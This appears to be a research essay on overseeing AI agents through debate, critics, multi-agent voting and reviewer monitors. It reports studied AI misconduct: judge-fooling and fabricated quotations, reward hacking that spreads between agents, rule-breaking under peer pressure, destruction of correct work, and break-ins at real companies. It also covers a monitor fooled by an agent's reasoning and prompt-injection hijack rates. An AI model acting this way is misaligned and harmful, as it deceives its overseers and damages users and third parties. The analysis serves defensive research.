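Suppose Alice supports a false claim with ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither agent can tell which. In the older game, Bob has a 10% chance of picking the false one. In the newer game, he can say that the overall claim is false and give each subclaim a 90% chance of being true. Alice will probably pick a true subclaim, for which Bob's estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If she obfuscates again in the next round, he will be off by about 1 point, so she gains very little from an error that neither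 agent can locate.

The same move could let Bob defeat a correct argument by doubting each part slightly. The protocol therefore requires the argument to be stable. If each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being reversed, then

$$\Pr(\text{the conclusion changes}) \le \rho\,\varepsilon$$

where a smaller ρ means a sturdier argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two-thirds of studies support. Overturning a quarter of the supporting studies is enough to remove the majority, so ρ is 4. An argument that fails if any one of ten steps fails has a ρ of 10, because a 10% chance of error in each step can be enough to guarantee that one of them is wrong.

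An honest prover is guaranteed an average reward of 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the depth of the breakdown. At a depth of 3, this is 1/256 for the drug argument and 1/10,000 for the ten-step one. Rewards this small would be hard to distinguish from noise in training. The amount of computation Bob needs also includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims per round. With ten subclaims, this factor is about a billion.

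Many arguments that a software change is safe look like the ten-step one, since a single broken program can cause an outage. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that Alice should supply overlapping tests, so that the conclusion doesn't depend on any one of them. She must also be able to answer every subclaim she relies on. If she can't find such an argument, she loses even when she is right, so the protocol errs toward false alarms rather than misses. The July 2026 revision of their paper corrected the main theorem's definition of stability.

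The guarantee against dishonest provers holds on average over many questions, so it is weak when unsafe actions are rare. If 0.2% of actions are unsafe, a system that is right about 99% of actions could still be wrong about every unsafe one.

### What happens with weaker judges

Most experiments compare debate with consultancy, in which one adviser argues for an answer and no one opposes it. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), judges in early experiments (Michael et al., 2023; Khan et al., 2024; Kenton et al., 2024) were more accurate with debate than with consultancy when the adviser had to defend the wrong answer half the time.

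Later researchers have qualified these results in two ways. First, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, note that debate did best when it revealed parts of a text that the judge couldn't see. Khan and colleagues found that debate's advantage shrank when the judge could read the text, and Kenton and colleagues found smaller gains in mathematics, coding and logic. Second, forcing an adviser to defend an answer it would not have chosen makes consultancy look worse than it needs to.

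Elasky and colleagues removed both advantages. A stronger model solved a coding or logic problem, and a weaker judge saw the problem and the solution. In the debate condition, a critic chose whether to agree with the solution. In the comparison condition, the first model defended its own solution without a critic. The judge's score is macro-F1, which gives equal weight to performance on right and wrong solutions:

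| Stronger model and judge | Task | Change in judge's score with a critic (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 |

The gain for the larger Qwen pair was only 7.3 points with a simpler prompt, and the last two changes were not statistically significant. In the three pairs that improved, the rate at which judges accepted wrong solutions fell by 7 to 10 points, without judges rejecting many more right ones. The critic helped only if it was better than the judge at recognizing wrong solutions and the judge checked its claims. In the two pairs that didn't improve, judges checked much less after a critic gave its opinion. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, but a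 designer can test both conditions before relying on a critic.

Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference. Almost all the benefit came from a single independent critique, which is encouraging for anyone who wants a safeguard that uses little compute. But it also means these gains don't come from narrowing a dispute over several turns, the feature that makes debate so powerful in theory.

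People may benefit from debate where some models don't. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested 507 people on unfamiliar scientific and technical topics, with Claude Opus 4.5 arguing both sides. They arranged the groups so that about half the participants began with a false belief about the topic. They also tested weaker models without giving them any belief in advance:

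| Judge | Correct before debate | Correct after debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The changes for people, GPT-5.2 and Gemma were statistically significant. People who heard a single adviser went from 51.3% to 48.8%, so advice alone didn't help them. However, the debate group had started well below chance and had more room to improve. The percentages imply that this group had about 92 members. That gives a margin of error of roughly 10 points, so its final accuracy was not clearly better than chance.

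A judge can also reward style. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people judged AI debates about detective stories with known culprits. In some debates, one side used jargon, logical fallacies, extra length or an early framing of the evidence. Verdicts moved 8.6 percentage points toward that side, whether it was accusing the culprit or an innocent suspect. The researchers had kept only manipulated debates that swayed at least one AI judge toward the manipulating side and none away from it, so typical rhetoric may have a smaller effect. Still, an agent trained to win such debates would learn these tactics.

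### Training agents to debate

Irving and colleagues expected the main benefit of debate to come from training, which most experiments leave out. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on mathematics problems and used the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. In the comparison condition, the model wrote solutions and earned a reward when the judge accepted them. In the debate condition, the same model also wrote critiques, and its reward as critic was 1 minus its reward as solver.

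Without a critic, the solver learned to fool the judge. By 60% of the way through training, nearly all its answers included text that imitated the judge or the critic, and its rewards rose while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and the solver's peak accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one. Training on the correct answers gave 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. With a critic, accuracy also didn't collapse after its peak, which matters more in practice because an operator without the correct answers wouldn't know when to stop training.

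Critics learned to exploit the judge too. In early trials without word limits, they wrote at length and won almost every time. When the researchers weakened the judge, critics invented quotations from the solution and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem. Letting the solver reply made the weakened judge more reliable. With the normal judge, a reply didn't help, which agrees with Elasky and colleagues. Rebuttals may therefore be worth including mainly when the judge is too weak to check a critique alone.

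### Mediation in place of opposition

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* that agents shouldn't be set against each other to persuade a weak judge, because the judge can't tell a true argument from a sophisticated false one. Human mediators usually help the parties resolve a dispute themselves. In their version, two advisers find the crux, meaning the premise or step on which their disagreement depends. Each then reconsiders and either keeps its answer or adopts the other's. After at most five turns, the judge reads the exchange and answers.

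They tested this on 620 expert-level questions on which two strong models had disagreed and one of them was right. Averaged over two pairs of advisers, two weak judges and three sets of questions, the results were:

| Help for the judge | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 19.6% |
| Debate with fixed positions | 49.2% |
| Separate advice from both models | 57.0% |
| Mediated discussion | 62.1% |

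The researchers explain the difference with a simple approximation:

$$\text{accuracy} \approx \Pr(\text{both advisers end up right}) + \Pr(\text{they still disagree}) \times s$$

Here s is the judge's chance of choosing the right answer from the two offered. Debate with fixed positions leaves every case in the second term. A judge with no relevant ability has an s of one-half, and the debate result is close to that. Mediation moves cases into the first term, where the judge's weakness hardly matters. Mediation's advantage disappeared with stronger judges.

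Mediation made the judge nearly irrelevant. In tests with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the advisers agreed on 607 of the 620 questions, and the judge accepted their shared answer in all but two of those cases. Always trusting the stronger adviser in each pair would have worked slightly better than mediation, since that adviser alone was right on 64.6% of the questions. On the hardest questions, accuracy with the GPT-4o and Claude pair was about 38% after mediation, compared with about 57% when the judge read their advice separately.

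For an escalation rule, the more serious problem is that mediation removes the disagreement that could have alerted a human. Every question in the test began with such a disagreement, but the reported figures imply that on about a third of the questions, both advisers ended up agreeing on the wrong answer, which the researchers call an agreement trap. A system that uses mediation should therefore record the original disagreement and use it to decide whether to escalate, as Nguyen and colleagues advise for agents that consult one another. Jiang and colleagues also assume that the advisers are broadly honest, whereas the 2018 proposal was meant to work even if one of them lies.

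### What debate adds to an escalation rule

Debate can make an escalated case much easier to decide. In the database example, a person who knows only that two reviewers disagree about deleting a column would have to investigate the whole change. After a debate, the person has a specific question to answer about which version of the billing program is running.

But if a designer assigns one agent to oppose every action, the fact that it disagrees is no evidence that an action is unsafe. In the earlier example of 10,000 actions, of which 20 were unsafe, this agent would object to all 10,000, so an objection would leave the chance that an action is unsafe at 0.2%.

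Irving and colleagues didn't intend this, since their agents may give the same answer. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras likewise suggest that, after training, users should trust an agent's output unless its opponent points out a flaw. That rule relies on the opponent staying silent when it finds no flaw. In the experiment by Kenton and colleagues, the critic often conceded early in training but rarely did later, even when instructed to confirm correct solutions. It received more reward for objecting, so it learned to find skipped steps and quibble over wording.

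A system with such a critic could escalate when the judge sides with the critic or is unsure, but its escalations would be only as reliable as the judge. Carro and colleagues found that people who were at least 85% confident after a debate, 28% of those tested, were right 75% of the time, compared with 61% for everyone. Confidence is useful for deciding which verdicts need another look, but a quarter of the confident verdicts were still wrong.

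Another option is to reward the critic for being right instead of for winning. Kenton and colleagues found that a critic trained on known answers learned to recognize wrong solutions accurately but was slow to learn to convince the judge. Such a critic could agree with most actions, so its objections would again be informative. For coding agents, the known answers could come from planted unsafe actions.

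The system could also have reviewers judge each action separately first, and hold a debate only when they disagree. With the earlier pair of reviewers, that means about 400 debates for 10,000 actions, and each debate gives the human a narrower question. To catch unsafe actions that both reviewers approve, the system would also need a critic to check some approved actions, most sensibly those that can't be undone.

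## What happens to disagreement when agents talk to each other

Agents can also influence one another without a judge. In multi-agent discussion, several agents answer a question separately, read one another's answers and then answer again. After a few rounds, the system takes a majority vote. Researchers often call this "multi-agent debate", although the agents don't have to take opposing sides. Yilun Du and colleagues proposed an early version in 2023 and reported that it improved factual accuracy and reasoning.

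Discussion could help an escalation rule by settling easy disputes, so a human sees fewer and harder cases. It could also ruin the rule if agents just go along with the majority.

### Discussion compared with a simple vote

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, separated the benefit of talking from the benefit of having several agents. Five copies of a model answered questions from seven test sets. In the version below, each agent saw all the others' answers before revising:

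| Average accuracy | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Vote on first answers | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Vote after two rounds of discussion | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Vote after five rounds of discussion | 70.5% | 67.6% |

Voting before any discussion worked best on average, but the results varied widely between tasks. Five rounds of discussion lowered the accuracy of the Qwen agents' vote from 99% to 67% on arithmetic, but raised it from 79% to 81% on medical exam questions. These are small models, but this kind of discussion still didn't beat the initial vote when the researchers repeated two of the tests with the larger Qwen2.5-32B.

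To explain the pattern, Choi and colleagues model each agent as keeping a tally for every possible answer. After each round, the agent adds the answers it has read to its tally:

$$p_t = \frac{a_{t-1} + c_t}{A_{t-1} + n}$$

Here p is the agent's chance of giving the right answer, a is its tally for that answer, A is its total tally, and c is how many of the n answers it read were right. Suppose five agents each start with a tally of 3 for the right answer and 2 for a wrong one, so each has a 60% chance of being right. Each agent reads five answers, including its own. On average three are right, so its tally for the right answer becomes 6 out of 10 and its chance stays at 60%. If four are right, the chance rises to 70%, and if two are right, it falls to 50%. These changes cancel out on average, so the agent's belief is a martingale, meaning that its expected next value is its current value.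 Choi and colleagues prove this for any agent whose belief matches the average belief of the agents it reads.

The model also implies that discussion can make disagreement a worse alarm. Before the round, two of these agents give different answers 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). Afterward, their chances of being right have all risen or fallen together, and the figure averages about 46%. On average, no agent is more likely to be right than before, but the agents are more likely to be wrong together, so their vote is less reliable.

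All this assumes that agents count answers and ignore arguments. The model does not cover cases where an agent reads a convincing proof or learns a fact that only one of the others knew.

### Five reviewers and one round of discussion

Suppose five reviewers judge the command that deletes old branches. Three approve it and two flag it. The reviewers then see one another's verdicts but learn nothing else, and the two who objected switch their votes. The final vote is 5 to 0, so a system that checks only the final vote runs the command.

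The system could instead read the first votes, or look for reviewers who changed their vote. The table compares the three triggers, with votes to pass listed first:

| What happens in the discussion | First votes | Final votes | First votes split? | Final votes split? | Any vote changed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two reviewers follow the majority | 3–2 | 5–0 | Yes | No | Yes |
| A reviewer quotes the user's explicit permission | 3–2 | 5–0 | Yes | No | Yes |
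| Nobody moves | 3–2 | 3–2 | Yes | Yes | No |
| A reviewer finds this morning's work among the branches | 5–0 | 2–3 | No | Yes | Yes |
| All five share a mistake | 5–0 | 5–0 | No | No | No |

The top two rows have identical votes, but telling the user about the command is necessary in one and a waste of time in the other. A change of vote is a poor trigger on its own because it misses disputes in which no reviewer switches sides. Escalating when either the first or the final votes are split covers every row in which the reviewers ever disagreed.

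The cost of losing the first votes can be large. Take the earlier 10,000 actions, of which 20 are unsafe, and give all five reviewers the same error rates as the original pair, with independent errors. Suppose also that discussion always brings everyone round to the majority's view, and that a person sees whatever the rule flags:

| A person sees the action if | Unsafe actions missed, of 20 | Safe actions sent to a person, of 9,980 |
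|---|---|---|
| Any first vote is a flag | 0.006 | 959 |
| At least two first votes are flags | 0.13 | 38 |
| Any final vote is a flag | 1.2 | 0.8 |

Discussion nearly eliminates false alarms, but it lets through about 180 times as many unsafe actions as the most cautious rule. Nearly nine in ten of the unsafe actions it lets through began as a 3 to 2 split. The middle rule looks like the best tradeoff for most work, but designers can use it only if they kept the first votes. Real reviewers share some errors, so all three rules would miss more unsafe actions than this in practice.

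### Following the crowd

Real agents often, though not always, adopt the majority's view, and sometimes doing so would be rational. *Social Learning of Ranking* (2026) explains how this can happen when reviewers vote one after another, each with some private evidence and a view of the earlier votes. The first reviewer votes according to its own evidence. If the second agrees, the third has two votes to weigh against its own evidence, so it follows them even if its evidence points the other way. Every later reviewer does the same, which economists call an information cascade. If each reviewer's evidence points the right way 70% of the time, about 15% of cascades settle on the wrong verdict (the first two votes agree 58% of the time and are both wrong 9% of the time). Adding reviewers doesn't lower that rate, because votes cast after a cascade starts add no information.

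Hashemi, Ji and colleagues tested 13 models for herding in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (October 2026). They copied a well-known experiment in which people downloaded unfamiliar songs. Each agent saw 48 new song titles, chose four, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. Some groups of agents saw how many recommendations each song already had, while others chose independently.

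Seeing the counts changed every model's recommendations. On average, the agents moved about nine times as far from independent choices as people had in the original experiment, and about four times as far when the most popular songs came first. With that ordering, for all 13 models, the first 30 agents' choices predicted a song's later popularity better than its appeal to independent agents did. The comparison with people is loose because people heard the songs and the agents only read lyrics. Taste also has no right answer. More capable models herded less, and GPT-5 came close to the human level, so the problem may be smaller in the best current systems.

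Agents may also keep a dissenting view to themselves. In *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026), researchers gave agents a private belief and let them follow a group conversation. Some models conformed in public more than 83% of the time even without a prompt to fit in. Although 80% of the group was privately opposed, agents asked in private after the discussion underestimated that share by 14 to 38 percentage points, depending on the model. An operator reading such a conversation would see near agreement among agents that mostly held the opposite view. This is a strong reason to collect votes privately.

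Agents seem especially likely to be swayed by teammates who change their minds. *Peer pressure works on AI agents* (Laurmaa, 2026) describes tests at the security company Check Point. An agent had to complete a report but wasn't allowed to open the folder that held a file it needed. It could read updates from ten scripted teammates. When teammates argued for opening the folder, violations fell from 33% to between 9% and 17%. When teammates first promised to obey the rule and then reported that they had reconsidered, violations rose from 44% with no such reversals to 98% with eight. The researchers had tuned the task so that the agent started undecided, which probably enlarged the effect.

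Across more than 400 violations, the agent never cited its teammates as a reason. So a monitor that reads agents' explanations could miss this influence, but a log of who changed their vote, and when, would show it.

### Why an agent can't filter its own revisions

One remedy is to let agents correct wrong answers but stop them from abandoning right ones. When Choi and colleagues froze every correct answer as soon as an agent gave it, the Qwen agents' accuracy after five rounds rose from 71% to 83%. But they could do this only because they knew the answers.

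Hu argued in *One Axis, No Brake* (July 2026) that no system can tell harmful revisions from helpful ones without knowing whether the original answer was right. A revision is harmful if it abandons a right answer and helpful if it corrects a wrong one. Suppose a reviewer flags the branch deletion, then switches after seeing four other reviewers pass it. To decide whether to block the switch, the system has to know whether the flag was right, which is the question it set out to answer.

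A filter inside the system can therefore be only as good as the model's signals of its own correctness. Hu measured these signals in six families of open models. The best ones, such as stated confidence or the model's internal activity, had an AUROC between 0.64 and 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing. One filter based on confidence blocked about 95% of harmful revisions but also most of the helpful ones. Judging revisions by the model's written reasons worked no better than chance (0.46).

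That last result may be weak evidence about richer discussions, because Hu's agents learned only how many peers had chosen another answer and, in some tests, how confident those peers were. They had no new facts to cite, so they could hardly give informative reasons for switching.

Hu also let groups of agents revise their answers repeatedly. On questions that invite common misconceptions, groups that started mostly right reached the right consensus 71% to 100% of the time, compared with 0% to 32% for groups that started mostly wrong. Increasing the group from 6 agents to 24 didn't help. A correct minority lost at least 71% of the time, although few questions had one. Showing agents their peers' confidence made no difference. This conflicts with work cited in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026), where agents followed peers mainly when they themselves were unsure and the peers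 seemed confident.

I think Hu's argument is sound, but it weakens the case for escalation less than the case for automatic correction. A system that calls a human can treat the reviewer's switch as a sign of doubt without determining whether the switch was right.

### When an objection does the damage

The danger discussed so far is that objections disappear. An objection can also cause harm if the agent that receives it tries too hard to put things right.

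*You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 365 tasks in which someone wrongly blames an agent's finished, correct work for a problem. In one task, the head of infrastructure blames a website's security certificate for an error. The agent finds no replacement certificate and recognizes that removing the current one would disable secure connections, but it removes the certificate anyway and the site goes down. The files the agent can read support leaving the certificate alone, but the evidence that would settle the matter is on an outside provider's dashboard. The agent should therefore leave its work as it is and ask for that evidence.

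The researchers ran 14 recent models in Claude Code and measured damage by replaying later events, such as 60 attempts to connect to the website. The worst model, MiniMax-M2.7, damaged correct work in 60% of runs. Weaker models tended to accept the blame and act on it, but stronger ones often found the evidence that their work was right and damaged it anyway. Agents were more likely to damage work they had just finished than work that came with saved evidence.

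False alarms from a reviewer could plausibly do the same, although the accusations in the benchmark came mainly from people and project files. In Claude Code and Codex, objections usually go back to the agent, so a mistaken one could lead it to change something that worked. That would do much more harm than wasting a minute of someone's time. It is safer for an objection to pause the action without inviting the agent to undo anything. Mao and colleagues also tried a gate in the software around the agent, which cut the damage by 74%. The gate relied on signals from the benchmark, so an operator would have to find substitutes.

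### How cheating spreads through a team

A correct objection can also fail by showing other agents what to copy. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, fixing the design and predictions of each in advance. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting flaws in the grading. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code could not pass. The instructions forbade writing code to get around a test and told agents to report any task they couldn't complete, so an agent that made the faulty test pass had cheated.

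Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In teams, agents could open a record of their teammates' code, where an automatic check had labeled each submission "accepted" or "rejected". Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The effect appeared in every OpenAI model tested and in two small open models. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

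Disagreement is a misleading measure of cheating in a team like this. If 94% of agents cheat, two agents chosen at random behave differently only 11% of the time, the same as if 6% cheated. In Vaid's networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the code of six neighbors, cheating on the first problem spread from 11% to 30% of agents in three rounds. By my calculation, the share of pairs that behaved differently would have risen from 20% to 42%. An alarm based on disagreement would therefore go off most often while cheating is spreading and less often once almost every agent cheats.

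Rejecting the cheat didn't reliably stop later agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. The next agents saw the cheat in the record, nearly always marked as rejected, and 59 of the 172 cheated anyway. One explanation is that the record contained working code for a test that honest code couldn't pass, so agents could learn the method from it even though the reviewer had correctly objected. Vaid hasn't tested whether deleting rejected cheats from the record would prevent this, but deleting them seems a sensible precaution.

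Warnings from honest agents worked much better before the system had accepted anything. When an unlabeled record showed one cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning in the team chat reduced that number to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2. In another experiment, 20% of agents cheated after a warning if the cheat was unlabeled, but 82% did if the record marked it as accepted. A system should therefore collect objections before it marks any work as approved.

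Vaid's tasks were all programming problems with one faulty test. Most experiments used a single model, and in most the researcher planted the first cheat. Evidence from real incidents supports the same conclusion but is harder to interpret. In July 2026, OpenAI agents under test left notes for one another on a makeshift message board and broke into another company's systems. Laurmaa quotes one note: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." But the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* points out that agents probably found the board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat. Some of them may have cheated without encouragement. Vaid's experiments avoid this problem because the researcher decided which agents saw a cheat.

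### When discussion brings new evidence

Defenders of discussion can reply that most of these experiments gave agents no useful information to exchange. Hu's agents saw a count of answers, and Hashemi's saw a count of recommendations. In real work, one agent may have read a file that the others haven't, and discussion would let it share what it found.

*Measuring Consensus in AI Agent Networks* (2026) has four agents estimate how many workers a shift needs. All read the same brief, and each also learns one private fact about the coming week. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the brief implies 10 workers and each private fact adds 2. Every agent first estimates 12, but the correct answer is 18 because all four facts count. Voting on the first estimates or averaging them still gives 12, so the agents have to exchange facts to reach 18. A trigger that checks only the first estimates for disagreement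 would find none and would not call in a human.

Agents don't yet pool facts reliably. *你的AI可能“抱团”骗你？* (冷眸, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's experiments where information was scattered among the agents, even the best groups chose the right option only about 85% of the time, less often than a single agent that had all the facts. Making the agents more skeptical suppressed correct dissent, and making them more open left them easier to manipulate.

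Several agents may also rely on the same piece of evidence. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), groups that read a shared feed accepted false rumors more than half the time, even when a judge could check the original material. As agents summarize and repeat one another, a guess can start to look like a fact confirmed by several sources. The researchers suggest recording which evidence supports each conclusion and which connections an agent added itself.

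A good procedure would therefore keep the first votes and let the discussion overrule them only for a reason that someone can check. Each reviewer votes privately, as Nguyen and colleagues advise. The reviewers then exchange evidence without seeing a tally, and vote again. If a reviewer drops its objection to the branch deletion because another quotes the user as saying "including the ones on the server", a program can search the user's messages for those words and let the command run if it finds them. If the reviewer switches without citing anything new, the original objection stands and the system asks the user.

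## Whether disagreement catches misaligned actions as well as mistakes

Most of the evidence on disagreement comes from questions with a right answer. A misaligned action can be different, because an agent might know that the user wouldn't want branches deleted and delete them anyway to finish the job. Whether a reviewer objects depends on what went wrong in the agent and whether the same thing went wrong in the reviewer.

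| Why the agent proposes the deletion | What the reviewer probably does | Do they split? |
|---|---|---|
| It makes an isolated slip, such as typing the wrong pattern | Notices the slip | Usually |
| It read a file in which an attacker had planted an instruction | Objects, if it hasn't read the file | Usually |
| It wrongly believes the branches are spare copies | Approves, if it believes the same | No |
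| Its training rewarded finishing tasks over respecting limits | Approves, if its own training did too | Rarely |
| It expects leniency from a reviewer that favors its work | Approves, or objects too mildly to matter | Rarely |

The earlier findings apply fairly directly to slips and shared misconceptions, because both also occur on exams. Exams have no real counterpart to planted instructions or shared incentives.

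### Slips and planted instructions

The most direct evidence on unsafe conduct comes from developers' own tests of the reviewers that check an agent's actions. Trębacz and colleagues give figures for Codex, and Anthropic gives figures for Claude Code:

| Test | Unsafe actions the reviewer missed |
|---|---|
| Codex, invented cases of overstepping | 9.7% |
| Codex, invented cases of planted instructions | 0.7% |
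| Claude Code, 1,000 invented attempts to leak data | 5.7% |
| Claude Code, 52 real cases of overstepping | 17% |

The tests differ too much to rank the two products. But the only test that used real actions had the most misses, which suggests that invented cases may be too easy. False alarms were rare for both products. Codex's reviewer denied 0.9% of the requests that users had approved, and some of those denials may have been right, since users sometimes approve requests carelessly.

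Instructions planted in a file or web page should make the agent and its reviewer disagree when the reviewer hasn't seen them. Claude Code's classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the files and web pages the agent has read, so it flags sending passwords to an outside address whatever the agent has read. Anthropic also hides the agent's explanations from the classifier so that the agent can't talk it into a bad decision. When the company tried including the explanations and the results of commands, the classifier did worse on cases where the agent overstepped. It missed the fewest of these cases when shown only the commands, but it then blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

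In an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned, the testing company Trajectory Labs made 720 attempts to hijack each agent with planted instructions. The success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex was 19% without a reviewer and 5.8% with Codex's reviewer. No attempts succeeded against three Claude models with Claude Code's safeguards on, but fewer than one in a thousand succeeded with them off, so that result is weak evidence about Claude Code's reviewer. The testers had developed the attacks against an older Claude model, and OpenAI has since updated its reviewer.

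None of these tests involved an agent deliberately hiding its aims. Trębacz and colleagues say that Codex's reviewer does not protect against this, because such an agent could make requests that look harmless to the reviewer.

### When two reviewers accept the same false claim

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied pairs of models that each judged the same statements true or false. They call it false agreement when both accept a false one. Their formula extends the earlier one for two reviewers' joint misses to models that wrongly accept different shares of false statements, p₁ and p₂, with correlation ρ between their errors:

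$$\text{false agreement} = p_1 p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

If two models have error rates of 10% and 5% and their errors are independent, they agree on a wrong answer 0.5% of the time, and disagreement exposes 90% of the better model's errors. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, they agree on a wrong answer about 2.5% of the time, and disagreement exposes only half of the better model's errors.

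The researchers tested 15 open models on five sets of statements, using both the models' answers and probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. Disagreement between two probes exposed only 39% to 43% of the more accurate probe's errors. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation but barely changed false agreement, which fell from 9.8% to 8.9% with one kind of probe and rose from 8.4% to 8.9% with another. False agreement in individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so a designer would learn much more from measuring a particular pair than from checking who made the models.

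Measuring whether two reviewers share errors normally requires knowing which statements are true. Gorbett and colleagues found a partial way around this. They pair each statement with its opposite, such as "the user authorized this deletion" and "the user did not authorize this deletion". Exactly one is true, so if two reviewers each accept both statements, they have both accepted the false one, and we can tell this without knowing what the user authorized.

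Suppose two reviewers judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false statement in 10 of them. In 6 of the 10, both also accept the true statement, so the check finds those errors. In the other 4, both reject the true statement, so their answers are consistent. Two reviewers who were right would also accept one statement and reject the other, so no analysis of the verdicts alone could find these 4 errors.

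After a correction for the models' tendency to say yes, the check found between 30% and 78% of false agreement in their answers, depending on the set of statements. For probes, it found between 5% and 77%. A designer can also look at the probes' confidence, which helps catch hesitant errors but not confident ones. Among the tenth of agreed statements on which the probes were least confident, 23% were false, compared with 10% of all agreed statements.

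These were fixed statements, mostly about facts, and Gorbett and colleagues did not test whether agents' actions were safe. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models broke into real systems during hacking exercises. In one, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. The model kept writing in its reasoning that the internet it had reached was a simulation.

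Anthropic then ran one of its safety monitors, built on Claude Opus 4.8, over the record of the incident. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because it accepted the false claim in the agent's reasoning that nothing was real. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left the commands and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

Hiding the reasoning can also make a monitor less effective, though. In another incident, an internal research model realized that its target was real and wrote in its reasoning about the harm it had done. The monitor flagged that passage but none of the commands or results, so it would probably have missed the incident without the reasoning.

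A designer could run the monitor both ways and escalate when the verdicts differ. By my reading, the two versions would have disagreed in both incidents, even though they are the same model with the same instructions. Whether the idea is practical depends on how often they would disagree about harmless work, which Anthropic doesn't say. A related result also favors giving components different evidence. Fresh copies of Mythos 5 that saw the result of one command at a time, without the history, were much more likely to recognize a real system than the copy in the middle of the exercise.

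The way a system delegates work can also mislead reviewers. When one Claude Code agent delegates a task to another, its instruction takes the place of the user's message, so any task looks authorized to a reviewer that sees only the second agent. Anthropic therefore also reviews the instruction when the first agent delegates the task.

### The security tests of 2026

Models from other developers behaved much like Anthropic's. Semafor reported in August 2026 that models from Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI had all broken into outside organizations while the security company Irregular was testing them. Meta said its model had acted "in a manner similar to previously reported instances with other companies" (Deccan Chronicle, *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing*, 2026). In September, Google confirmed that Gemini had entered three companies' systems in another test by Irregular (Xinhua,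 *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test*, 2026).

Models from four developers attacked real companies, so a reviewer from a different developer may not object to such an attack either. This evidence is limited, however, because Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the disclosed attacks to a single scenario. Irregular's engineers had invented a company name for the scenario that turned out to match a real web address. Internet access was on by mistake, the developers had switched off their usual safeguards, and the task was to break into something. The problem arose in fewer than one in 10,000 of Irregular's advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps.

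Those conditions make it hard to infer that the models share a flaw, because a careful human tester with the same false briefing might also have attacked the wrong company. They weaken the lesson for review panels less, because reviewers on a panel also share their circumstances. The reviewers all judge the same action, often on the same misleading evidence, and the alarm works only if at least one of them notices that the evidence is misleading.

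Separate tests reduce the worry that everything came from Irregular's mistake. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute found models had deceived real people online. In the institute's incident with Mythos 5, the testers had provided internet access on purpose, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). These were still hacking tests without the usual safeguards, so they are weak evidence about ordinary work.

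Anthropic's reruns are more informative about second opinions, because they put different models in exactly the same position. For three of the four incidents, the company took the record up to a point just before a harmful step and let nine of its models choose what to do next. The table gives the approximate share of reruns in which a model did not go ahead:

| Model choosing the next step | Mythos 5 incident | Internal model incident | Opus 4.7 incident |
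|---|---|---|---|
| The model that caused the incident | 23% | Near 0% | 17% |
| Opus 4.8 | 80% | 25% | 48% |
| Opus 5 | 100% | Near 0% | 48% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 85% | 75% | 82% |

Opus 5 would have been an ideal second opinion in the Mythos 5 incident but useless in the one involving the internal model. A designer who had tested it only on the first would have trusted it far too much. Mythos 5.1 did well in all three incidents, which shows that two models from one developer can behave very differently. However, the models were choosing their own next steps, and they might be stricter when reviewing another agent's.

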